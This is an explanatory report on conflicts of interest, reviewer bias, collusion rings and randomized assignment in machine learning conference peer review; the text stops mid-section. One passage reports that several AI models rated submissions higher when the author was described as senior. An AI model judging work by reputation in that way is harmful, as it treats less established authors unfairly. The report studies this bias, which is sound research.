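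People can also declare too many conflicts. An author who bars enough experts can avoid a knowledgeable reviewer or steer the paper towards a chosen one. Leyton-Brown and colleagues found one person who listed 35 institutional domains and another who declared conflicts with 57 people who had not declared one in return. For this reason, SIGGRAPH Asia forbids authors to mark someone as a conflict just to avoid them, and ICML may reject all of an offender's papers without review.

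### What the rules do not catch

Two researchers who have run the same workshop for five years and go on holiday together would pass every automatic check if they had never written a paper together or shared an employer. NeurIPS, ICML and JMLR all require people to declare close friendships, but none of them defines how close a friendship must be to count, and a friend who wants to review the paper has a reason not to declare it. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) also forbids judging papers by personal loyalty. The organisers can therefore punish a biased review if they can prove the bias, but the friend can still be assigned the paper.

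Former co-authors can review each other's papers again when the time limit expires. Suppose two people wrote eight papers together, the last in June 2022. One could review the other's paper at NeurIPS in 2026, but ACL would bar them until June 2027. ICML's rule against "frequent" collaborators might cover them, although ICML doesn't define the word. AAAI 2021 would have barred them permanently, because it treated more than six joint papers as a conflict however old the papers were. For other co-authors it used a five-year limit, because its organisers thought a lifetime ban on all co-authors would exclude people who had not interacted in years.

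Rivals can have as strong an interest in a decision as friends. If two teams submit nearly the same method to ICML, a member of one may review the other's paper and gain by delaying it. ICML does not require authors to discuss work made public less than two months before the deadline. This removes one excuse for rejecting the competing paper, but the reviewer may still gain by delaying it. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) considers barring direct competitors but urges caution, because they may also be the most knowledgeable reviewers.

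Shared funding can create a common interest between people who have never met. Suppose one foundation pays for most research in a small field, and a reviewer who depends on its grants receives a paper about the foundation's main project. None of the five definitions lists a shared funder as a conflict. SIGGRAPH Asia counts people who wrote a grant proposal together, but not people who applied separately to the same funder. JMLR asks authors to list their funding from the past 36 months, including donated hardware and computing services. An editor would need the same information about reviewers to find common funders.

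A reviewer's employer may also have a stake in a paper's result. Suppose a university team finds a security flaw in a company's coding assistant, and the paper goes to an engineer who works on that product. The engineer has no tie to the authors, so the software finds no conflict. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* tells committee members to disclose any conflict, but the only one it explicitly calls disqualifying is a close tie to the authors. The general clauses at ACL and JMLR could cover the engineer's conflict if the engineer reports it, which would be easy even under double-blind review because the paper names the product.

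The definitions in the table cover only ties to authors, but reviewers of the same paper may also be close to one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. AAAI 2021 discouraged such pairings by subtracting 0.3 from the assignment objective when two reviewers of the same paper had written together, and 0.2 when they had a co-author in common. Match scores ran from 0 to 1, so these penalties were large enough to change many assignments. In a simulation on the conference's data, the new system assigned 118 pairs of past co-authors to review a paper together, compared with 509 under the previous year's method. Adding the co-authorship penalty alone lowered the average match score by only 1.17%.

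### What authors must disclose about money

ICML 2026 requires authors to disclose financial and other substantial interests that could reasonably seem to influence a submission. Its example is a company paying for research that evaluates or promotes the company's own product. Only the program chairs and the integrity chair see the disclosure, but if it matters for judging the paper, the program chairs may share limited details with the rest of the committee while keeping the authors anonymous. Accepted papers must include a short statement of relevant conflicts and funding.

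Reviewers normally assess a company-funded evaluation without knowing who paid for it. Naming the funder would often reveal where the authors work, and a reviewer might dismiss sound research because of its source. But a reviewer who knew about the funding might check more carefully whether the authors had chosen tests that suited the product. The program chairs have to decide when the funding matters, and they have time to look closely at only a few disclosures.

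TMLR collects information on authors' funding and competing interests, but withholds it from reviewers until after the decision. JMLR's form covers more of the authors' outside income, such as honoraria and pay from part-time jobs and advisory boards.

### How many experts the rules remove

The following example is invented. A subfield has 150 qualified reviewers. A paper's authors have written with 40 of them recently, and 35 work for the authors' employer. Fifteen people are in both groups, so the number barred is

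$$40 + 35 - 15 = 60,$$

or 40% of the subfield. The other 90 could easily supply four reviewers for this one paper, but they also have to review everyone else's. The 60 probably include many of the people who know the method best, because they helped to develop it.

If another author joins from a second company that employs 25 of the remaining 90, the rules bar 85 people, or 57%, even if the new author has never met most of the 25. This is why so many experts can't review papers from large laboratories. ACL Rolling Review's 2022 guidance includes a complaint from someone at a big technology company about having conflicts with 500 people they had never met.

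Papers with many authors lose experts in a similar way, since each author brings more co-authors. If each author has a conflict with a fraction $q$ of the subfield, and these ties are independent, a paper with $n$ authors loses

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If each author has a conflict with $q = 8\%$ of the subfield, a paper with three authors loses 22% of its potential reviewers, one with six loses 39% and one with twelve loses 63%. The real increase is slower, because coauthors tend to know the same people. A single research report with 200 authors also puts each of them in conflict with the other 199 for three years at NeurIPS.

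The rules exclude a paper's likely friends but not its likely opponents, so the reviewers who remain are also less likely to be sympathetic. Suppose 30 of the 150 people in the first example follow a rival approach and none of them has a conflict. They make up 20% of the subfield but 33% of those still eligible. If the conference picked four reviewers at random, the chance of getting at least one rival would be 59% from the whole subfield and 81% from those still eligible.

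Conflict rules at machine learning conferences bar some specialists from reviewing a paper, but nobody appears to have published what share. The closest figures come from AAAI 2021. If each of its conflicts barred one reviewer from one paper, the average submission lost about 300 of nearly 10,000 reviewers, or 3%. The share among specialists must be much higher, because researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field.

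Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that the median paper had 1,446 qualified reviewers, and concluded that losing a few would do little harm. But they counted anyone with a match score of at least 0.15 out of 1 as qualified, which is a low bar. Only 43 of these people had also bid positively on the median paper. Losing 40% of them would leave about 26. That is still enough for a typical paper, but the same percentage loss could be serious for a paper with far fewer willing experts.

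*An Algorithm to Determine Peer-Reviewers* calls it a paradox that many of the most qualified reviewers necessarily have conflicts. ACL Rolling Review notes that giving each paper to the reviewers who know least about it could minimise conflicts but would produce bad reviews.

One response is to treat a distant tie as less serious than a close one. PACMan2 sorts a reviewer's collaborators into three levels: anyone they have written with, anyone they have written at least three papers with, and anyone who was one of the first three authors on a paper they shared in the past three years. A conference could bar only the closest ties and apply a penalty to the others. This would stop a student and supervisor who wrote most of a paper together from reviewing each other, without barring two people from the middle of a 200-author list.

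Barring people with more distant connections in the co-authorship network would remove far more people. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) linked authors to the papers they had submitted to ICLR 2017. Joint submissions alone connected 371 authors and 133 papers, about 27% of the total, in a single group. Most of the links ran through a few people, and without them the largest group shrank to 55 authors.

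## Do reviewers favour authors they are close to or names they recognize?

Conferences bar recent co-authors from reviewing each other's papers, but let reviewers judge papers by their co-authors' co-authors. The best data on how scores vary with co-authorship distance come from neuroscience, not machine learning.

### Scores and co-authorship distance

Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, examined 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts that PLOS ONE received in 2011 and 2012. They used a publication database to build a co-authorship network of 1.8 million researchers, then measured the distance from each reviewer to the manuscript's nearest author. The distance was 1 if the two had written together, 2 if they only shared a co-author, and 3 or more otherwise. Scores ran from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept).

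Reviewers closer to a manuscript's authors gave it higher scores. In the first round, past co-authors scored a manuscript 0.42 points higher on average than reviewers of the same manuscript at distance 3 or more. Adjusting for the reviewers' seniority and number of connections reduced the gap to 0.23 points. Reviewers at distance 2 gave scores 0.09 points higher than those further away. In a model with similar adjustments, past co-authors had a 7% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20% for the most distant reviewers.

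Authors had suggested more than half of the past co-authors who reviewed their papers, and a smaller share of the more distant reviewers. Suggested reviewers tend to be lenient anyway, and the analysis did not adjust for who suggested the reviewer. Some of the apparent effect of closeness may therefore come from authors suggesting their own reviewers.

Closer reviewers may be kinder because of favouritism or because they share a school of thought with the authors. Researchers who agree on methods and assumptions tend to write papers together. Teplitskiy and colleagues think schools of thought matter more than favouritism. PLOS ONE judges papers only on validity and has no fixed number of places, so reviewers have little to gain from favours. Reviewers at distance 2 should have almost no reason to do favours, yet they were still kinder than reviewers further away.

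This argument is suggestive at best, because two people who have never written together may still be friends, and a gap of 0.09 points is small. The study also had no independent measure of manuscript quality, so the close reviewers may have been too generous or the distant ones too harsh. Closeness explained less than 1% of the variation in scores among reviewers of the same manuscript, so most of their disagreement had other causes.

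If schools of thought do explain the pattern, they also give established authors an advantage that does not depend on anyone recognizing their names. A professor who has trained 30 students probably belongs to a large school, so an editor who picks experts on the topic will often pick other members of that school. A newcomer with an unusual approach is more likely to get reviewers who don't share it.

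### Close reviewers also know more

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied how committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) choose which grant applications to fund. Li treated a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work.

Applicants cited by many committee members may simply be better scientists, so Li compared applicants cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of *permanent* members. The study's online appendix, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, reports that these applicants were of statistically similar quality. Even so, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 2.2%, according to Teplitskiy and colleagues' summary of the study.

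But committees that included close members were also better at picking the applications that later earned many citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives Li's estimate that excluding these members would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Measuring quality by citations may favour close members somewhat, since people in a subfield probably know what their subfield will cite.

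*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded grant applications in which reviewers whose own work was closer to the proposal judged it more harshly. Perhaps specialists notice more flaws and are more lenient only when they know who wrote the proposal, but evidence from grant applications can't show whether this is true of papers.

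A simple model shows why nobody can work out the best distance from first principles. Suppose reviewers at distance $d$ overrate a paper by $b(d)$ on average, and their scores also contain random errors with standard deviation $\sigma(d)$. If $n$ such reviewers judge independently, the expected squared error of their average score is

$$b(d)^2 + \frac{\sigma(d)^2}{n}.$$

More distant reviewers have a smaller bias $b$, but they know less, so their random error $\sigma$ is larger. The numbers in this table are invented.

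| Reviewers | Bias | Random error | Squared error, one reviewer | Squared error, four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Middle distance | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Strangers | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

A close reviewer is better than a stranger when a paper has only one reviewer, but four strangers are better than four close reviewers, because averaging shrinks random errors but leaves a bias that all four share. Reviewers at a middle distance do best in both columns, but only because of the numbers chosen. If strangers' random error were 0.65 instead of 0.80, strangers would do best in both.

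To find out whether a co-author's co-author is a better judge than a stranger, a conference would have to measure both bias and accuracy at each distance in the co-authorship network. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured how bias changes with distance but not how accuracy does. Li measured both, but for grants, so ICML cannot tell from either study which reviewer would be better. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different parts of the network, which would at least stop all of a paper's reviewers from sharing the same bias.

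### Hiding the authors' names

Reviewers can also favour people they have never met. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested this at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split 242 reviewers into equal single-blind and double-blind groups and gave each of 500 papers two reviewers from each group. Only the single-blind group could see the authors' names and affiliations, both when bidding for papers and when reviewing them.

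The researchers used the double-blind scores to estimate each paper's quality. They then checked whether the authors' identities helped predict a positive score from the single-blind reviewers. The results are odds multipliers, which the last column converts to probabilities for a paper that would otherwise have a 40% chance of a positive score.

| The paper has | Share of papers | Odds multiplier | 40% chance becomes |
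|---|---|---|---|
| An author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 18% | 2.10 | 58% |
| A famous author | 16% | 1.63 | 52% |
| An author at a top-50 university | 27% | 1.58 | 51% |
| A female author | 44% | 0.78 (not significant) | 34% |

Authors counted as famous if they had at least 100 papers in total and at least three at earlier WSDM conferences. Names also affected the bidding. Single-blind reviewers bid on about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for double-blind reviewers, and their bids leaned slightly towards papers from top universities and companies.

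These multipliers are probably somewhat too high. Two double-blind reviewers give only a rough estimate of a paper's quality, since the correlation between their scores was 0.38. If famous authors write better papers on average, a famous author's paper is likely to be slightly better than another paper with the same estimate. A reviewer who ignored the names would still tend to prefer it, and the analysis would count this as bias. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that the set-up could also find bias where there was none, because the two groups bid on papers under different conditions and software then assigned the papers non-randomly. They proposed a different design and more robust tests.

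Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment at an orthopaedics journal that sent every reviewer the same fabricated manuscript, so that differences between papers could not affect the results. The manuscript listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as authors. Among the 119 reviewers, those who could see the names were significantly more favourable. Older results are less consistent. In an experiment with 1,498 papers at the American Economic Review in the late 1980s, letting reviewers see the names made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but helped those in the middle.

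WSDM switched to double-blind review after the 2017 experiment, and ICLR did the same in 2018. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) compared ICLR's scores before and after the change. They divided each year's papers into thirds by how often other researchers had cited the authors. Average scores for the most-cited third fell significantly between 2017 and 2018, while the other two thirds showed no significant change. Scores did not shift this way between 2018 and 2019, when review was double-blind in both years.

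Hiding authors' names had no significant effect on which papers ICLR accepted, probably because many of the affected papers were good enough to get in anyway. ICLR accepted about half of submissions then. It accepts a smaller share now, so the same drop in review scores could matter more. Reviewers also disagreed more once they could not see the names, as we would expect if they had previously relied on the same clue.

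Sun and colleagues also found that papers ICLR rejected in 2018 went on to earn fewer citations than those it rejected in 2017. They take this as a sign that double-blind reviewers were better at spotting weak papers. But they acknowledge that double-blind review may instead have led reviewers to reject more novel work, which often takes longer to gather citations. When reviewers could see names, famous authors may have been able to get risky ideas accepted on the strength of their reputations.

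In other settings, less prestigious authors have gained from anonymity. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) describes a policy that encouraged but did not require authors to anonymize their papers. The policy raised positive reviews by 2.4% and acceptances by 5.6% for low-prestige authors. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) cites a finding that newcomers are about twice as common at double-blind conferences as at single-blind ones. The difference was largest for experienced researchers from elsewhere, and absent for people new to the whole field. This could mean reviewers who see names favour members of their own community, but double-blind conferences may also differ in other ways.

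### What preprints give away

Double-blind review often fails to hide the authors. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* mentions a study in which 48.6% of reviewers correctly identified them. When ICLR switched to double-blind review, many authors seem to have realised that an early preprint would reveal their identity. Sun and colleagues found that, among papers with preprints, the share first posted after the decision rose from 12% in 2017 to 55% in 2018. Many reviewers could still learn the names, so comparisons of ICLR before and after the change probably understate the effect of full anonymity. *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* (2020), which used the same change to look for bias in the wording of reviews, makes this point about its own estimates.

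*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the 13,726 submissions that received a decision at ICLR 2026, the most recent complete round. Of these, 38% had a preprint before reviewing began. The researchers sorted institutions into ten tiers of prestige and compared ratings with the authors' average tier. From the bottom tier to the top, ratings rose by about 0.64 points on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10 for papers with an early preprint, and by about 0.45 points for those without one.

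The difference of 0.19 points is statistically significant, but it shrinks to 0.06 and loses significance if a team's prestige is measured only by the first author's institution. Zhao and colleagues treat the observational gap as an upper bound, because authors who post early also tend to be at more prestigious institutions. They cite an earlier analysis of five years of ICLR papers, which found that posting a preprint early had only a small effect on acceptance, and that the effect was similar regardless of the authors' reputation. Most of the link between prestige and ratings appears even without a preprint, and that part could exist because prestigious teams write better papers.

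Zhao and colleagues also had five AI models rate each of 600 submissions several times, changing only the description of the author. All but GPT-5.6 Sol gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the description changed from "a less established researcher" to a senior one with over 100,000 citations. This is good evidence about those models, which matters to a conference whose reviewers use them, but much weaker evidence about people, who rarely see an author described so bluntly.

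### The benefit of the doubt

An area chair can ignore a reviewer's preference for a famous name, but may also have preferences of their own. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) reported strong institutional bias in ICLR decisions from 2017 to 2020, even among papers with similar scores. Another version of the study, *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020), traced most of the effect to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell.

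In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025, focusing on the 10,416 whose average scores were close to the point where half of all papers are accepted. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 in the other. A stricter test, which shuffled the prestige labels at random, could not distinguish either gap from chance.

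The gap reappeared at ICLR 2026, however. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered their plan before they collected any data from that conference. Among its 5,486 borderline papers, the gap was 2.8 percentage points, and it passed the stricter test. The effect is in the same direction as the one Tran and colleagues reported, but it is modest, at 28 fewer acceptances for every 1,000 borderline papers from less prestigious institutions.

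Preprints seem to account for nearly all of the gap. In the 2019 to 2025 data, it was 3.4 points among papers with a preprint before the decision and 0.2 points among the rest. Area chairs could have come across the preprints by chance, without breaking any rule. But authors choose whether to post preprints, so papers with them may also differ in ways that the scores don't reflect.

An area chair reads the paper and the discussion, and may notice strengths that the scores don't reflect. If those strengths are more common in papers from top institutions, a gap in acceptance rates at equal scores isn't necessarily unfair. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore checked how often the papers were later cited. If area chairs had demanded more of less prestigious authors, the accepted papers by those authors should have been better, and so cited more, than other accepted papers with the same scores. They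 were cited less. Rejected papers by less prestigious authors were also cited less than other rejected papers with the same scores.

This is evidence against a higher bar, but prestigious authors also attract citations because people know them, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. Area chairs might also use a famous institution as a rough guide to quality. If that guide were accurate, papers from both groups would do equally well later, and the test would not detect this. Double-blind review is supposed to prevent area chairs from using such a guide, whether or not it is accurate.

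Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the gap arises in the area chairs' decisions and not in the reviewers' scores. Their evidence about the scores is weaker, because they selected papers that had similar scores. Zhao and colleagues, who looked at papers across the whole range of scores, found a small difference in the ratings.

The same data show no consistent disadvantage for other groups. At equal scores, papers from outside a list of Western, rich and democratic countries did slightly better than others from 2019 to 2025 and slightly worse in 2026, but neither result passed the stricter test. Among papers with preprints, those from outside the list did 2.6 points worse, so revealing the authors may hurt them too. For teams with at least one woman, the two parts of the older data gave opposite results, and the 2026 round showed no gap.

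### Knowing that a paper was rejected before

Reviewers can also react to a paper's submission history. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the trial reviews that students wrote to qualify as ICML 2020 reviewers. About half of the 133 students, chosen at random, read in a checklist on the paper's first page that NeurIPS had rejected it the year before. The students did not know that this was part of an experiment.

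Reviewers who saw the note scored the same papers 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They marked down quality more than any other criterion, and their scores for originality did not differ significantly.

A loss of 0.78 points can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. At ICML 2012, papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as those with 2.33. The loss is equivalent to about 0.26 points on that scale, so if all of a paper's reviewers knew about an earlier rejection, its average could fall by most of the gap between those two scores.

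Reviewers have some reason to mark down a previously rejected paper, since rejected papers are weaker on average. But conference organizers want a fresh opinion, and if new reviewers rely on the earlier decision, one unlucky rejection makes another more likely. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* (Stelmakh, 2020) suggests withholding a paper's history until reviewers have submitted their first reviews.

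This would not help much if reviewers can look up a paper's submission history, and ICLR leaves rejected papers online. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 ICLR 2025 participants and asked them to rank five possible effects of publishing rejected papers and their reviews. About 41% ranked bias against resubmissions first. About 30% said they sometimes avoid conferences with this policy, and 235 of the 411 who explained why mentioned this bias. But the evidence for the bias comes from one experiment with novice reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that senior reviewers may behave differently, and no newer study cited here tests them.

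### Reviewing a competitor

Under reciprocal reviewing, nearly every reviewer also has a competing paper. The experimental evidence that this makes people harsher comes from outside science. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing in which participants judged one another's creative work. More competition led to more self-serving reviews and more disagreement between reviewers. Scientists have long suspected reviewers of self-interest too. In a 1985 survey of applicants for US National Cancer Institute grants, more than 30% thought that reviewers stole applicants' ideas.

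At a very large conference, a reviewer gains almost nothing by getting a random paper rejected. Suppose ICML had a fixed number of places, and a harsh review kept out one paper that would otherwise have got in. If the reviewer's own paper were one of 500 with an equal chance of taking the free place, its chance of acceptance would rise by 0.2 percentage points. At a workshop with 20 such papers, it would rise by 5 percentage points.

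The incentive to mark down a competing paper is much stronger for a reviewer who has submitted nearly the same idea. Matching software makes it more likely that such a reviewer is assigned the paper, because it selects reviewers whose past work resembles the submission. To distinguish rivalry from expert criticism, an experimenter would need to compare equally expert reviewers, some with a competing paper and some without.

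## How can reviewer assignment be manipulated, and what stops it?

Matching software relies on the bids, publications, employers and conflicts that authors and reviewers report. Someone who reports these dishonestly can raise their chance of reviewing a particular paper, either to help its authors or to get it rejected.

### Collusion rings

In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a collusion ring at an unnamed artificial intelligence conference. The ring's members submitted papers and told one another the titles, which broke double-blind review. They hid their ties and bid on each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts, then wrote very positive reviews of the ones they were assigned. Some may also have lobbied area chairs privately. Colluders occasionally threatened honest reviewers whose names they had learned. Some colluders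 changed their names on the conference website during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

The rewards can be large because some countries tie promotions and salaries to the number of papers a researcher publishes at certain conferences. Senior researchers can also draw junior ones into a collusion ring. Littman wrote the article after learning of a junior researcher in computer architecture who may have taken his own life rather than continue in a possible ring.

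Times Higher Education reported in *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such practices. After the article appeared, many more scholars told Littman of similar behaviour elsewhere in computer science. NeurIPS now states in its handbook that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years.

Nobody knows how common collusion is. These disclosures don't include the number of rings the organisers investigated or the number of papers involved. The known cases are a minimum, because a successful ring's reviews look like ordinary enthusiastic ones.

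### Bids and text

Bids are the easiest input to abuse. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated one dishonest reviewer at a conference with the 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers of ICLR 2018. The other reviewers bid honestly, in patterns modelled on NIPS 2016. A dishonest reviewer with the eighth-highest text similarity to the target paper never got it without bidding, but always got it by bidding strategically. Strategic bids got even a reviewer ranked 100th in similarity the paper more than a quarter of the time.

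Hostile reviewers can also use bidding to get assigned papers they want rejected, which Jecmen and colleagues call torpedo reviewing. If two or three reviewers out of hundreds dislike a new line of research, they can bid for every paper on it and give each one a terrible review.

To prevent such manipulation, CVPR and ACL Rolling Review have stopped collecting bids. But *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) shows that an author and a reviewer working together can also manipulate text matching. The software compares the paper's abstract, which the author controls, with the reviewer's past papers, which the reviewer controls. In tests with the 7,900 reviewers of NeurIPS 2023, a reviewer who would naturally have ranked 101st for a paper reached the top five about 92% of the time. A top-five rank makes the assignment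 much more likely but does not guarantee it.

Honest reviewers may not notice that an abstract has been manipulated. Hsieh and colleagues gave 58 researchers papers with abstracts that a language model had either manipulated or harmlessly paraphrased. The participants judged 24% of the manipulated abstracts inconsistent with the paper, compared with 6% of the paraphrased ones, but none of them suspected bad intent.

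Hsieh and colleagues recommend that conferences require reviewers to keep more papers in their profiles, and that the software average the similarities of those papers instead of taking the highest. When reviewers kept their full lists, manipulating the abstract alone reached the top five 49% of the time if the software used the highest similarity and 32% if it used the average. These changes can make honest matches worse. A reviewer who has changed fields has good reason to drop old papers, and many students don't have ten papers to list. The researchers alerted a conference platform, which has since added safeguards that a major AI conference has used.

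### False profiles and false conflicts

Some people have created fake reviewer identities, as authors did at the journals that retracted papers over faked reviews. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenReview staff found 94 fake profiles of reviewers and area chairs in investigations in 2024 and April 2025. A dishonest researcher would sign up with another researcher's name and publications, then try to get assigned to review their own papers. Some created several such profiles.

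All 94 had email addresses that OpenReview had verified by sending a confirmation link. Ninety-two of the addresses belonged to reputable universities, many of which let members and visitors create extra addresses under other names. The other two used the domains of defunct institutions. An institutional address is therefore weak proof of identity. Yet under the NeurIPS 2026 rules, a new profile with one becomes active automatically, while other new profiles can wait up to two weeks for moderation.

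Shah and colleagues suggest checking that a reviewer uses the same account that submitted their earlier papers. A newcomer has no earlier papers on the site, so an established researcher could vouch for them and face consequences if the newcomer turns out to be fake. Organisers should also look closely at profiles created shortly before a deadline. A fake reviewer who escapes notice once may return every year, because many conferences import their reviewer lists from the previous edition.

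The AAAI 2021 organisers looked for authors who were steering the assignment with false conflicts of interest. They flagged anyone who had listed at least eight institutional domains, at least 15 conflicts with people they had never co-authored a paper with, or at least ten conflicts that the other person had not declared in return. According to Leyton-Brown and colleagues, the organisers checked each case by hand and deleted the conflicts that the author's public profile did not justify.

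### Randomized assignment

Each of these defences protects one input, whereas randomized assignment limits what a colluder can gain from manipulating any input. The organisers choose a number $q$ between 0 and 1 and cap each reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper at $q$.

The ordinary assignment program decides whether reviewer $r$ gets paper $p$. Jecmen and colleagues' version instead sets the probability $F_{r,p}$ that this happens. It maximizes the expected total similarity,

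$$\max_{F}\ \sum_{r \in R}\sum_{p \in P} S_{r,p}\,F_{r,p},$$

under the same constraints on reviewers per paper, workload and barred pairs as before, plus the new limit

$$0 \le F_{r,p} \le q \ \text{ for every pair}.$$

With $q = 1$, this is the ordinary program.

The software must then turn the probabilities into an assignment that gives every paper its reviewers and overloads nobody. It finds a loop of reviewer-paper pairs whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and alternately raises and lowers them by the same amount until at least one reaches 0 or 1. It picks one of the two possible directions for these changes at random, with odds that keep every pair's overall probability at $F_{r,p}$. It repeats this until every value is 0 or 1.

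In the earlier example, two papers needed one reviewer each. The best assignment gave paper 1 to reviewer A and paper 2 to reviewer B, for a total similarity of 1.2. Swapping the reviewers lowered the total to 1.1.

With $q = 0.5$, all four probabilities have to be one half, since each paper has only two possible reviewers. The software in effect tosses a coin between the two assignments. The expected total is

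$$0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times 1.1 = 1.15,$$

a loss of about 4%. Now suppose B has secretly agreed to help the author of paper 1, and raises their similarity to that paper from 0.6 to 1.0. Without the limit, the swap now appears to be worth 1.5 instead of 1.1, so B is certain to get the paper.

| | No limit | Limit of one half |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total similarity, honest scores | 1.20 | 1.15 |
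| Chance that B gets paper 1, honest scores | 0% | 50% |
| Chance that B gets paper 1 after manipulation | 100% | 50% |

Manipulation no longer helps B, but B now gets paper 1 half the time even without it. The effect is this large only because the example has two reviewers. In the ICLR simulation, the limit slightly raised the chances of some poorly matched colluders, who would rarely have succeeded without it.

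### What the limit guarantees and what it costs

The guarantee holds however the reviewer manipulates the inputs, and whether they want to help or harm the paper. It also lets a conference publish its similarity scores and assignment program without revealing for certain who reviewed which paper.

However, the limit applies separately to each pair of reviewer and paper. If two colluders target the same paper and each has a 50% chance of being assigned it, it could still be certain that one of them will get it. A colluder who targets ten papers can expect to get up to five, if their workload allows. The limit also doesn't stop reviewers from making a deal after they have received their papers.

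Two colluders on one paper are especially dangerous because they can outvote an honest third reviewer. Jecmen and colleagues proved that limiting the chance of arbitrary pairs of reviewers being assigned to the same paper is NP-hard. But if organisers sort reviewers into separate groups, such as one for each university, the software can easily keep any two members of a group off the same paper. In a test on the ICLR 2018 data with random groups of 15, this rule did not make the assignment any worse.

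A limit of one half lowered total similarity on those data to 90.8% of the best possible. The loss is probably greater for papers that few people understand than for papers in crowded fields, which have plenty of other good reviewers. If a paper needs four reviewers and only five people understand it, the ordinary program could assign four of them, but with a limit of one half the paper gets at most 2.5 of them on average.

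Leyton-Brown and colleagues decided against randomization at AAAI 2021 because it could make matches significantly worse. AAAI adopted it in 2022 and used it again in 2023. Saveski and colleagues found that it reduced the quality of reviews only marginally at AAAI 2022 and at the TPDP 2021 workshop, though they judged quality only by the reviewers' own ratings. OpenReview has offered the method since 2021. Nobody can measure how much manipulation it has prevented, because nobody knows which reviewers were trying to manipulate their assignments.

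In *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) found that the method can leave out randomness that would not make the matches worse. If three reviewers suit three papers equally well and each paper needs one reviewer, the software with $q = 0.5$ may choose between only two reviewers for each paper, with equal probability. Giving all three a one-third chance at each paper would produce equally good matches and make a colluder less likely to succeed.

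Their version replaces $F_{r,p}$ in the objective with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as

$$f(x) = x - \beta x^2,$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. In the example, let every similarity be 1. A paper with two possible reviewers at one half contributes $1 - \beta/2$ to the objective, and a paper with three at one third contributes $1 - \beta/3$. The software therefore prefers to spread the probability whenever $\beta$ is above 0.

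### Making exchanges harder

AAAI 2021 tried to prevent collusion without randomization, first by filtering bids. The organisers ignored all bids from any reviewer who made fewer than nine positive ones, since a few well-aimed bids can steer the assignment. They also ignored a reviewer's bids if at least 40% of the positive ones were on papers by one author, or if two people's bids on each other's papers made up at least 60% of all their positive bids. Honest people in a small field can easily cross these thresholds. The organisers accepted such mistakes, as they did wrongly inferred conflicts, because most papers had plenty of other reviewers.

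They then changed the assignment objective, subtracting 0.05 when two people who had bid on each other's papers would both get them and adding 0.1 for each additional region of the world among a paper's reviewers. The penalty described earlier, for assigning a paper to reviewers who had co-authored work with each other, was also meant to limit collusion. Colluders have to know each other, so reviewers from different places who have never worked together are less likely to belong to the same ring. Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that all these rules together lowered the average match score only marginally. ICML 2022, AAAI 2022 and IJCAI 2022, another large AI conference, adopted at least part of the system.

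Two colluders can get around the rule against two-way exchanges by returning the favour at a different conference. Leyton-Brown and colleagues later recommended penalising each half of an exchange separately, which would make this harder. Three people can also form a loop, in which A reviews B's paper, B reviews C's and C reviews A's. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to find assignments without such loops, but these assignments would still allow one-way favours.

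### Can a conference detect a ring?

If a conference could identify colluders, it would not have to weaken everyone else's matches. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether bids and authorship records are enough to identify them. They added artificial collusion rings to bids from a 2021 AI conference with 526 papers and to simulated bids for 2,446 computer science papers, then ran standard fraud-detection algorithms.

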